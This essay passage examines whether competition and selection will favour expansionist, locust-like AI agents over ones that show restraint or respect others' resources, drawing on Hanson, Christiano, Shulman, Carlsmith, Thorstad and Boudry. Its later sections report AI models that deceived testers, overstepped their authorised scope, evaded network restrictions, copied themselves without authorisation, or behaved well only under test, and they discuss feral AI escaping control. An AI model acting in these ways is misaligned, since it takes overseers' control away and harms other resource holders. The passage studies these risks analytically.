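An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so that G = 2. A lineage that launches earlier, when it has the resources for only 600 seeds, still has G = 1.2, so it grows and reaches the next oases first. A third lineage can overtake it by launching even earlier. The process stops only at G = 1, when an average of one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. By then, frontier colonists have given up all their surplus growth for speed, and a lineage that gave up any more would die out.

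Hanson concludes that colonists at the frontier will come to value mainly whatever helps them stay there. Colonists who fall behind but keep these preferences will hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The trunks stand for resources that grow too slowly to attract the first wave of colonists. Slower colonists with other preferences, such as restrained agents, might live on them, though Hanson acknowledges that he has not considered such later waves in much detail. His model therefore predicts who will dominate the frontier, but it doesn't imply that everyone else will disappear.

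The prediction also depends on colonists' values differing or changing, colonies being free to act on their values, and selection having enough time to work. *Space races* questions whether there will be enough rounds of selection. It says that Hanson's colonists make short journeys and so go through many generations. In its own model, seeds travel much further in far fewer generations, so competition among colonists might lead to different strategies. Hanson (2008) himself writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

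Hanson suggests that his model could also describe companies that colonise spaces of possible concepts and designs. For AI agents, the advantage of arriving first depends largely on whether someone already controls the resource. A cloud provider owns its new processors from the start and can limit how many each customer rents, so a fast agent cannot claim them all. But nobody can ration the customers of a market that doesn't exist yet, so the first agent to enter it may gain a lasting lead.

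### Selection among values

The same reasoning applies to values in general. An agent that wants to spread for its own sake will probably claim more territory than one that objects to disturbing untouched places. All else equal, the agents that end up with the most resources will therefore tend to have values that favour expansion. This claim, called the *grabby values selection thesis*, is hard to deny in this form. The dispute is about how strong the effect would be.

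Selection could operate within a civilisation, where groups with more expansive values gradually gain control of more resources, or between civilisations, where the more expansive ones claim more territory. Selection within a civilisation seems likely to matter more, because it has more opportunity to operate. But if one set of values became permanently fixed early on, for example in a dominant AI system whose goals nobody could change, only selection between civilisations would remain.

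Both effects may be weak. Selection within a civilisation requires many different agents to compete over a long period, with the winners gaining influence. The people now competing to control advanced AI may be more power-seeking than average, but perhaps not drastically so, and a government takeover of their projects could reverse this tendency.

Physical limits may prevent civilisations from differing much in how fast they expand. If good propulsion is available, even a mildly expansionist civilisation might travel close to the speed of light. Suppose that one civilisation expands at 99% of light speed and another, in a separate region, at 95%. The volume each has reached grows with the cube of its speed, so the slower one always has about 88% as much space as the faster one. Hanson makes a similar calculation for two waves from the same origin, where a wave moving at 79% of the faster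 one's speed covers half the volume.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that selection within our civilisation looks weak because the race for space has hardly begun. Suppose humans build an advanced AI system that does not lock in anyone's values and helps each group in proportion to its size. One group wants to expand as fast as possible, and another wants to expand only if it is safe. If they compete separately, the cautious group will probably fall behind. If the cautious people join the faster group to make it safer, they slow it down, and those who push hardest for safety are the most likely to lose their places in it.

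This reply shows how selection could become strong, but it assumes a long race in which no values become fixed and no authority sets limits. It also assumes that cautious people would act on their caution during the race. They might instead expand as fast as their rivals and pursue their other aims later. Their values could then survive.

### Losing share without losing holdings

*The Great Filter*, an essay about why we see no signs of alien civilisations, describes how selection might act on restrained colonists. According to the essay, those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others", so their share of the population shrinks even if nobody attacks them.

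Even slight restraint is enough. As an illustration, take two lineages that each start with one unit of resources and earn 10% per period. One reinvests all its earnings, so it grows by 10% per period. The other reinvests 90% and spends the rest on its own projects, so it grows by 9%. After t periods, the second lineage's share of the total is

1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)^t).

After 100 periods its share is about 29%, and after 500 it is about 1%, although its holdings grow throughout. After 100 periods it has about 5,500 units while its rival has about 13,800, and it spends about 50 units per period on its projects.

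*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) builds on an evolutionary model in which selection favours inherited behaviours that lead to higher population growth. In the illustration, the favoured behaviour is reinvesting everything. That might change if growth is risky, because selection depends on growth compounded over good and bad periods. Suppose a shock hits in one period out of twenty. The first lineage, which has no reserves, loses 60% of its resources in the shock. The second, which had put its unspent earnings into reserves, loses only 20%. If both grow at the same rates as before in the other nineteen periods, the first lineage averages about 4.6% growth per period and the second about 7.3%, so the more cautious lineage would gain share.

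The original illustration also assumes that there is always more to claim. Suppose instead that only 10,000 units exist. The two lineages will have claimed them all shortly before period 93, when the slower one has about 30%. After that, each can grow only by taking from the other. If both respect each other's holdings, the slower lineage keeps its roughly 3,000 units indefinitely and its share stops falling. A limited supply can therefore protect a restrained lineage from being outgrown completely, as long as its rival does not take what it holds.

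But by then the rival has more than twice as many resources to fight with. The proof that Bourgeois is stable assumes that owners and intruders are equally likely to win a fight. A race for unclaimed resources can make that assumption false before anyone has attacked an owner.

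## The case that restrained values can match their competitors

The argument that selection favours expansion assumes that agents with restrained values also compete with restraint, but they may not have to. Competition in markets, wars and races for territory rewards what agents do, whatever their final values. One agent might accumulate computing power because it wants to grow, and another because it wants to search for new medicines in fifty years' time. If they acquire it equally fast, neither displaces the other. On this view, an agent with restrained values can survive by copying whatever conduct wins and deciding later how to use the resources it gains.

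### Copying the winning strategy

Christiano (2019) gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, where "stealing" a strategy means imitating it. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from humans') could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence, such as money or computing power, that its holder can later use for almost any purpose.

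The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The proof works because both players have the same options, and the assumption about AI holds only to the extent that humans and their rivals do too.

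Suppose unaligned AI systems control 10% of the world's resources and humans control 90%. If the humans split into nine equal groups and each group copies the AI systems' strategy, every group should do as well as the AI systems, and humans should still have about 90% in the long run.

This works only if the humans invest as much as their rivals. Christiano accepts that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, which may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage. In the example, if humans spend half their resources on present needs while the AI systems save everything, humans hold 45 of the remaining 55 parts, or 82%. Their share then stays at 82% as long as both sides invest equally well. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he too worried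 about people neglecting the long term, and in particular about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

Humans must also be able to copy strategies that they don't understand. Wei Dai saw a tension here, because an AI system that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes, while an unaligned rival will exploit them. Christiano answered that the user could ask for flexible influence and let the AI system judge which resources are worth having. That requires AI systems that are as capable as their rivals and reliably obedient, so the assumption depends on a good deal of success in AI safety.

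### What a different purpose costs

Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, tries to estimate how much growth a civilisation gives up by wanting something besides growth. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible.

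The Eudaimonians can travel at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start making happy lives. Before that, the only thing they carry that the Locusts don't is a set of instructions. A self-replicating probe already needs an enormous store of data, and the instructions might add one part in a billion to it. Because the engines, fuel and machinery could weigh far more than the data, Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, which is negligible compared with the effects of chance events such as meteorite impacts.

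The Eudaimonians also depend on there being a limit to how many galaxies can be claimed, because without one, any speed penalty would eventually be decisive. The expansion of the universe sets this limit by carrying distant galaxies away from us, so only those within a few billion light-years are reachable. Shulman adds that digital copies can check themselves for errors, so their instructions should survive billions of years of replication much better than an animal's genes would.

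Commenters on the post pointed out that the plan also requires the Eudaimonians to have the foresight and self-control to compete as aggressively as the Locusts and then stop. It requires that no faster-spreading mutants arise among their probes, and that the Eudaimonians can defend what they have claimed. One reply was that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

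The estimate is low because the Eudaimonians postpone everything they care about. Similarly, a trading agent that will give away its fortune in thirty years needs only one extra instruction and can otherwise trade like its rivals, whereas one that gives away 5% of its profits every year grows more slowly from the start.

### Competitors that want only to grow

Locusts also appear in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave in July 2025. He is less confident than Shulman that good values can keep up. He asks whether some goals would be a handicap even if we could reliably give AI systems any goal we liked. This worry is separate from employment. Carlsmith expects AI systems to outperform human workers at nearly everything in the long run, but they could still do all the competing on behalf of human values. When parents hire a guard for their children, for example,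 the guard does the work but the parents' values direct it.

Carlsmith thinks that discussions of competition often confuse two problems. One is *negative-sum* competition, in which everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Hanson's colonists burn resources to outrun one another, and countries in an arms race buy weapons with money they would all rather spend on something else. Because all parties would prefer to stop, they have a reason to make binding agreements. Carlsmith is optimistic that they often could, especially if better technology makes commitments more credible.

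Agreements don't help if one competitor wants what the others regard as waste. Carlsmith calls values *locust-like* if they favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. He contrasts them with the values of a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal. A paperclip maximiser wants galaxies as raw material, so it would agree with its rivals not to burn them. A locust-like agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and it has no reason to agree to stop. It would also refuse to limit its weapons. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because an agent that wants to use the galaxy for something can't copy the locust-like strategy without destroying what it wants.

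Most power-maximisers are more like the paperclip maximiser. They want resources for some purpose, so at some point they would rather use what they have than spend it on getting more. Shulman's Eudaimonians would also burn resources, as long as this increased the total they could eventually use. A locust-like agent therefore gains an advantage over them only from the extra burning that they refuse to do. The advantage is large only if this extra burning, which is the most wasteful, still makes the agent much faster.

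Carlsmith lists several other reasons why agents with good values might be unable to copy their rivals:

- They may have moral constraints against lying, cheating or stealing.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but he considers this weak evidence about which political systems are the most competitive possible.
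- They may need to protect frail biological humans, which their rivals can ignore.
- A rival that doesn't mind if its successors have different values can save the cost of preventing such drift.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- A rival that doesn't stop to reflect may move faster, even if it is making mistakes by its own standards.

One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought the last of these could matter as much as locust-like values, because anyone who paused to think would fall behind in a race to launch space probes.

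In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that he had made his case easier by choosing the competitor. Some agents with bad values will have moral constraints or vulnerable dependants of their own. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over ours, but such values may never arise. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But locust-like values could develop gradually. An agent that starts to value growth for its own sake, even slightly, may gain a small edge, and selection could then strengthen the tendency.

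### Limits on competition

If agreements cannot stop locust-like agents, someone has to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating them and enforced limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress and military build-up. He believes the best futures would require a good deal of such prevention, at least for locust-like values.

He also finds the remedy frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who argue for central control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but they might get a totalitarian one, or a stagnant one in which the authorities keep out newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. The controls might also fail, because whoever imposed them would have to foresee internal conflicts and new circumstances, and hold back selection at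 many levels at once, while leaving people free to learn and change their minds.

Whether such limits are worth their risks depends partly on how bad unlimited competition would be. A locust-like civilisation would probably need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight its rivals, so it might contain consciousness, knowledge and perhaps some cooperation. Carlsmith still thinks such a civilisation could be very bad. One reader, who thought there was about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%.

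### What an agent gives up by copying

An agent that copies an expansionist rival keeps its values but gives up its non-rivalrous strategy, at least for a time. When a cloud provider releases ten thousand processors, for example, the agent has to try to rent them all before a power-maximiser does, whatever it eventually plans to do with them.

This postponement does the least harm to values that concern the distant future. An agent that wants as many happy lives as possible over the next billion years loses little by waiting. Even an agent that wants to leave room for others could rent the processors now and offer them to latecomers afterwards, though this would not help a latecomer that needed them in the meantime. An agent cannot postpone acting on values that concern the present, or on a wish to preserve something that the race uses up. An agent that wants wild places left alone could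 claim a planet and leave it untouched, but it could not use up the planet's resources to move faster in the race.

Respect for holdings is harder to postpone than restraint in expansion. If an agent treats it as a rule, copying a thief breaks the rule at once, and returning the goods later doesn't change that. How much the agent loses by following the rule depends on how often theft succeeds. A respectful agent has no reason to copy a thief where the Bourgeois convention holds, because theft is a losing strategy there. But if holders are defenceless, an opportunist gains something that a respectful agent can't match. The safest strategy may therefore be to race for unclaimed resources but never take what others hold. An agent that does this keeps up in the race and benefits from the convention's stability, but it shows no restraint in expansion.

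The postponement of restraint also has to end. Shulman's race ends when the reachable galaxies run out, but a market for computing power has no such limit in sight. An agent that plans to show restraint once it is safe from competitors may never reach that point, in which case its plans would make no difference to anyone else.

Agents may not need to postpone some values, because those values help them compete. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that kindness, fairness and anger at cheats evolved in humans under severe competition, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. He expects something similar among AI systems under conditions that include roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, repeated dealings, and memory of who behaved well. He describes a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" as a shortcut for agents that cannot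 work out each time whether theft would benefit them. He acknowledges that AI systems with enough computing power might simply do the calculation. They would then be opportunists, even if they nearly always calculated that cooperating was better.

A commenter on Beren's talk worried that calling the results "human values" was a sleight of hand. Friendship may evolve wherever allies are useful, but people also care about those who can do nothing for them. The competition Beren describes gives a clearer reason to respect a strong neighbour's resources than a weak one's.

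### How far theory predicts power-seeking

How much an agent has to copy its competitors depends on which competitors it meets. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these proofs fall well short of showing that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

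One of the proofs, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, bears directly on respect for others' resources. They divide the universe into regions and imagine a superintelligent agent that adds up how much it values the state of each. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip the region of resources whenever it can put them to better use elsewhere. Caring about the region doesn't necessarily protect it. If the region's best and worst states differ by at most 5 in the agent's valuation, and its resources would produce a gain of 8 elsewhere, the agent will still take them.

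Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since any agent that maximises a total will sacrifice one part of it for a larger gain in another. The result is alarming only if the agent places a low value on the region where humans live, and the proof gives no reason to expect that. Designers could give the region a high value, limit how much the agent can gain elsewhere, or add a rule against taking others' resources. In the model, an agent that respects others' holdings will always take them if the gain elsewhere is large enough. An agent bound by a strict rule would not, but the model leaves out such agents.

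A better-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns keeping options open. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward. They show that for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does at least as well by moving to where more options remain. The model often represents shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most arrangements of rewards favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove this.

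Thorstad argues that counting options establishes little. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers the most options, so by the same reasoning most arrangements of rewards favour going there. If this prediction seems wrong, counting options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do, but if it is right, designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. Thorstad also points out that a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are more ways to harm her than to help her.

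These criticisms don't show that AI agents will leave others' resources alone. Developers may fail to instil the scruples Thorstad has in mind, and competition may reward developers who don't try. But the proofs give little reason to expect locust-like agents in particular. In the proofs, power is a means to other ends, whereas a locust-like agent wants growth for its own sake. Such agents would have to arise some other way, such as through selection or deliberate design.

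### How large the advantage would have to be

If a locust-like agent did arise, its success would depend on how much faster it grew than a rival that copied it as closely as the rival's values allowed. Shulman's figure of a trillionth and Carlsmith's of 1% give opposite outcomes. If the slower civilisation starts 10 light-years closer to a line of distant galaxies but travels 1% more slowly, its rival overtakes it after about 1,000 light-years. With a speed difference of a trillionth, it stays ahead for about 10 trillion light-years, much further than either could ever go. The speed difference starts to matter at around one part in a billion, where the lead lasts for 10 billion light-years.

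The two figures measure different things, and neither comes from data. Shulman estimates how much an agent loses by carrying extra instructions, which is probably very little. Carlsmith offers 1% only as an illustration of what a civilisation might gain by burning resources that its rivals would save. Settling the disagreement about space would require knowing how much speed that extra burning adds, and whether those who arrive first can keep what they claim.

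For software agents competing on Earth, the corresponding quantity is the gap between their growth rates, which compounds for as long as they compete. If two agents start with equal resources and grow by 10% and 10.1% per period, the slower one still has 48% of the total after 100 periods and 39% after 500. With the one-percentage-point gap of the earlier example, it would have about 1% after 500 periods. An agent that only plans to use its wealth differently later may have almost no gap. The gap is wider for an agent that spends on present needs, turns down profitable thefts or takes time to reflect. Researchers could in principle measure how much each of these slows growth by running the agent against a copy of itself that only maximises growth.

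## The case that developers, not natural selection, decide which agents spread

A faster-growing agent spreads only if people keep running and copying it, and a company can withdraw its most profitable agent or never release it. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) build on this in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks. They agree with him that AI development involves variation, inheritance and differences in success, which are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But they argue that these conditions don't determine whether selection will favour selfish agents, because that depends on who or what does the selecting.

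### Darwinian spaces

Very different processes meet Lewontin's conditions. To compare them, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced *Darwinian spaces*, whose dimensions are the ways a process can be more or less typical of natural selection. Wild animals that vary, breed and pass on their traits with few errors are a typical case. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but do not mutate. Empires are also marginal, since they grow or shrink according to their strengths but have no distinct offspring.

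AI systems differ, or may differ, from wild populations on several dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss:

| | Wild populations | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of variation** | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Copying errors or designers' changes; it is unclear which will dominate |
| **Size of changes** | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs from scratch |
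| **Inheritance** | Mostly from parents | Also from competitors and older systems |
| **Selection** | Blind | By people who can partly foresee the results |

Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. In organisms with complex cells, a given DNA base pair typically changes no more than about once in ten billion copies, and evolution occurs even at that rate. Hendrycks does not make clear whether the corresponding changes in AI systems would be accidental or chosen by designers.

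Blind selection mostly has to proceed by small modifications, but engineers can make large changes without going through the intermediate steps. Aircraft designers, for example, use the laws of aerodynamics as well as trial and error, so they can often predict how a new wing will behave before anyone builds it.

Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, and some publish their models for anyone to modify. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lines of descent mix in this way. However, borrowing can also help a trait spread, since rivals can copy a profitable agent's settings long before its owner could displace them.

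In their view, the most important difference is that people with foresight direct the process. People can design the variants, choose among them, or both, but choosing matters more. Even if variants arose at random, whoever decided which to keep would determine what the population became.

### Domestication

Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because when dogs attack humans, people kill them or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich follow biologists in calling a population *domesticated* if humans control its reproduction and *feral* if it has escaped that control. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

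Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for blind selection. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that this difference doesn't matter for Lewontin's conditions, but they think it is crucial for predicting how AI agents will behave.

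"Selfish" is also ambiguous. Hendrycks broadly defines selfish behaviour as whatever helps an agent propagate its own information. One could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as using floppy ears to manipulate people into breeding more spaniels, and the definition comes close to covering this even though the spaniel is harmless.

Developers can change which agents spread in the hawk-dove game by penalising attacks. Suppose they delete some copies of any agent that attacks, which reduces a Hawk's payoff by F per contest. A lone Hawk among Doves then earns V − F instead of V, which is less than the Doves' V/2 whenever F exceeds V/2. With V = 2, any penalty above 1 stops Hawks from spreading. Domestication could therefore preserve agents that would otherwise die out, as long as developers detect the attacks and want to punish them.

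Boudry and Friederich argued in 2024 that developers, not natural selection, decided which AI systems spread. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, was not producing its successor by competing with other models and copying itself. They also expected developers to weed out systems that showed signs of selfishness or deceit. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, adds that companies rush to correct chatbots that encourage suicide, and that users now complain that some chatbots are too cautious.

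But Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to attack other animals or strangers, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. This matters especially for the treatment of others' resources. An agent that breaks into a competitor's account on its owner's instructions is obedient, and an owner who expected to get away with it might prefer that agent to one that refused. Selection for docility therefore protects the people who do the selecting, but protects other resource holders only if the selectors care about them or have to answer to them.

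### When the breeders compete

Hendrycks answers that competition would make developers' criteria drift toward whatever sells or wins. Boudry and Friederich respond that two industries, aviation and nuclear power, became safer while companies competed. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy generated, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

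Aviation mainly supports the claim that competition protects buyers. A plane crash harms the airline's own passengers, whereas an agent that steals usually harms people who aren't its customers. Nuclear power is a closer parallel because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. Boudry attributes its safety record largely to public fear of radiation and describes the resulting regulation as excessive. This suggests that outsiders are safe when they can impose rules on the industry and don't have to rely on customers' preferences.

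Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor regulators can concentrate on known failures, such as loss of coolant, but a general-purpose agent can cause harm in many ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich argue that neither difference makes selection favour selfishness, because developers and regulators would test general-purpose agents against many criteria, and breeders domesticated animals without knowing how genes work.

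The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. In April 2026 they published a paper on *evolvable AI*, AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeding has made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI systems for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That comparison offers little reassurance, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent with access to accounts and servers has many more opportunities to take what others hold.

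The three critics also object that no single breeder is in charge. As Boudry quotes them, users, hobbyists and competitors can easily copy and modify published models. Even if the original developer selects for docility, online platforms may select for engagement and adversaries for offensive capability. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without central direction, and that someone who breeds an AI system for attacks is still choosing deliberately. Boudry also argues that because breeders want different things, it is less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

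Selection by developers isn't blind, but that does little to protect those who hold resources. If a thief chooses an agent for its skill at emptying accounts, the agent will still empty them. Whether respectful agents persist depends on how many of the people selecting agents want ones that steal, and on how quickly those agents gain resources.

Developers may also spread a harmful trait by mistake. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent breaks into someone else's server once in 100,000 tasks, a developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no break-ins. Ten million tasks in use would still produce about a hundred. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, acknowledges some risk but notes that, until recently, breeders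 always had to judge by visible traits.

An agent that understood how developers choose which agents to keep might behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would do this for selfish reasons only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Natural selection could explain it only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers failed to notice and correct this, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution will create selfish agents, but an opportunist, which takes from holders who cannot defend themselves, need not have evolved gradually. Training that rewards profit could produce one directly, and testing that penalises only detected thefts could fail to screen it out.

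### When blind selection could return

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems competed for survival over many generations in a truly Darwinian way, they might well come to seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. Such competition could arise if systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. The copies could then compete for processing time and money. This might start with an accidental release, or with a rogue actor who deliberately set up a contest for survival.

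In Tierra, a simulation that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use as an example, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations, and nobody decides which ones survive. According to Boudry, this kind of digital evolution produces parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, which suggests that such competition could erode respect for others' resources. Tierra's programs, however, remain in a closed environment.

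Boudry and Friederich think that if AI systems escaped human control, sufficiently intelligent ones would plan their own development rather than evolve blindly. But planning would not guarantee restraint, because a system that designed its own successors might give them whatever traits brought in the most resources.

Boudry now considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. He agrees with his critics that they would be hard to eradicate, because an imperfect attempt spares the copies best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. A commenter on his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them, so feral AI systems might stay fairly docile. Any such docility would last only until selection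 had time to change them.

Researchers disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They don't attribute this behaviour to evolution, but they argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry points out that humans still set the tests even for the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose coding agents rewrite themselves. An agent's chance of producing a successor depends largely on its score on coding problems that people chose. Boudry still supports his critics' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

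### Recent decisions by developers

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

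A developer found that a variant overstepped its limits and declined to distribute it, which is the kind of selection Boudry and Friederich describe. But the case also suggests why such variants keep appearing. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within limits against pushing through obstacles. If customers want persistent agents, and such agents tend to overreach, developers will have to keep removing a trait that their own training encourages.

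OpenAI still plans to investigate the problem and refine the underlying model, which could shape later versions. Its decision to pause the release will have worked against overreach only if those versions overstep less. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute. The Next Web reported that the institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't measure how often the released product would overstep.

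Developers' control is also incomplete during training. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Reaching a chatbot falls far short of reproducing outside developers' control, but developers rely on the same kind of containment to domesticate agents.

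A decision by Anthropic, another leading AI developer, fits Hendrycks's view better. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition thus appears to have weakened a safety commitment. But the pledge was about when to stop development, so dropping it doesn't show that Anthropic had begun to favour agents that take others' resources.

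Single decisions like these can show that a criterion exists and that it sometimes outweighs a planned launch or gives way to competition, but not which agents will become more common, because that also depends on what other developers release and what customers adopt. Suppose ten developers each start with a tenth of the market. Nine release only agents that stay within their limits, and one releases an agent that doesn't. With the same decisions by developers, the overreaching agent's share could still vary widely. If its use grows by 10% a quarter relative to the others, it will have about 43% of the market after five years. If customers avoid it and its relative use shrinks by 10% a quarter, it will have about 1%.

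### What would settle the point

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know who chooses which variants to copy, which may be the companies that train models, the users who modify them, or the customers who decide which agents to run. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether an AI system and its surroundings contain a working evolutionary process. Assessors would examine whether the system can create new instances by itself, which prompts, memories or code persist, how variation arises, what selection pressures act, and what access the system has to the outside world. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's lineage. Researchers could use these records to compare the variants developers kept with those they rejected.

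Researchers would also need to know how the people who select agents measure success. A test that counts only completed tasks rewards an agent even if it used somebody else's processors without permission. Cases in which theft benefits the customer and harms only an outsider would be the most informative, because the developer then has a commercial reason to tolerate it. If developers consistently rejected thieving agents even in those cases, and customers did not move to less scrupulous suppliers, that would be strong evidence that domestication can preserve respect for others' resources.

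GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay within its authorised scope, but that standard only partly overlaps with respect for others' holdings. An agent stays within scope by doing only what its user has permitted, and a user can permit it to take what others hold. The standard has even less to do with restraint in expansion. An agent permitted to rent all ten thousand of a provider's new processors stays within scope when it does so, and a customer who wants the processors has little reason to prefer an agent that leaves some for others.

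## How far stability depends on costly fights and equal strength

Developers can select against theft only if they notice it and object to it. Where they don't, respect for others' resources is likely to last only if agents can expect to lose more than they gain by taking them. Under the Bourgeois convention, owners fight and intruders yield. Theft then brings an expected loss if the two sides are equally strong and the loser of a fight loses more than the resource is worth. Between software agents, one side may be stronger, and the loser may lose less than the resource is worth.

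### When an attack pays

Let p now be the probability that an intruder wins against an owner that fights back. The intruder gains V if it wins and loses C if it doesn't, so an attack is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average, while yielding is worth nothing. Attacking is therefore the better choice whenever

p > C/(V + C).

A higher C can protect weaker owners. With V = 2 and C = 10, the threshold is 10/12, or about 0.83, so an intruder that would win four fights out of five should still leave the owner alone. If C falls to 1, the threshold drops to 0.33, and an intruder should attack even an owner that would win three fights out of five.

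Maynard Smith and Parker derived the same threshold for contests between a large and a small animal. If the large animal's chance of winning is below the threshold, a convention that it gives way to the small one can be stable. They call this convention paradoxical and identify a weakness in the model's assumption that both animals know for certain which is larger.

In 1981 Peter Hammerstein modelled contests in which the two sides differ in both ownership and size, and only size affects who would win. Matsumura and Kobayashi (1998), in *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals*, extended his model to any difference that contestants might use to decide who yields. When C is five times V, as in the example, their formula implies that a convention favouring one side is stable if that side would win more than one fight in six. If both sides meet this condition, either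 convention can last, depending on the population's history. If one side is weaker than that, only the convention favouring its opponent can last. A convention favouring owners can therefore last even if they are moderately weaker than their opponents, but not if they are far weaker.

Matsumura and Kobayashi describe a dominant animal that weakens with age. It keeps winning without a fight even after its rival has become somewhat stronger, because attacking is still too risky for the rival, but it loses its position once it is much weaker. Similarly, a software agent whose security slowly fell behind might go for years without an attack and then suffer many at once, when its rivals' chance of success passed five in six.

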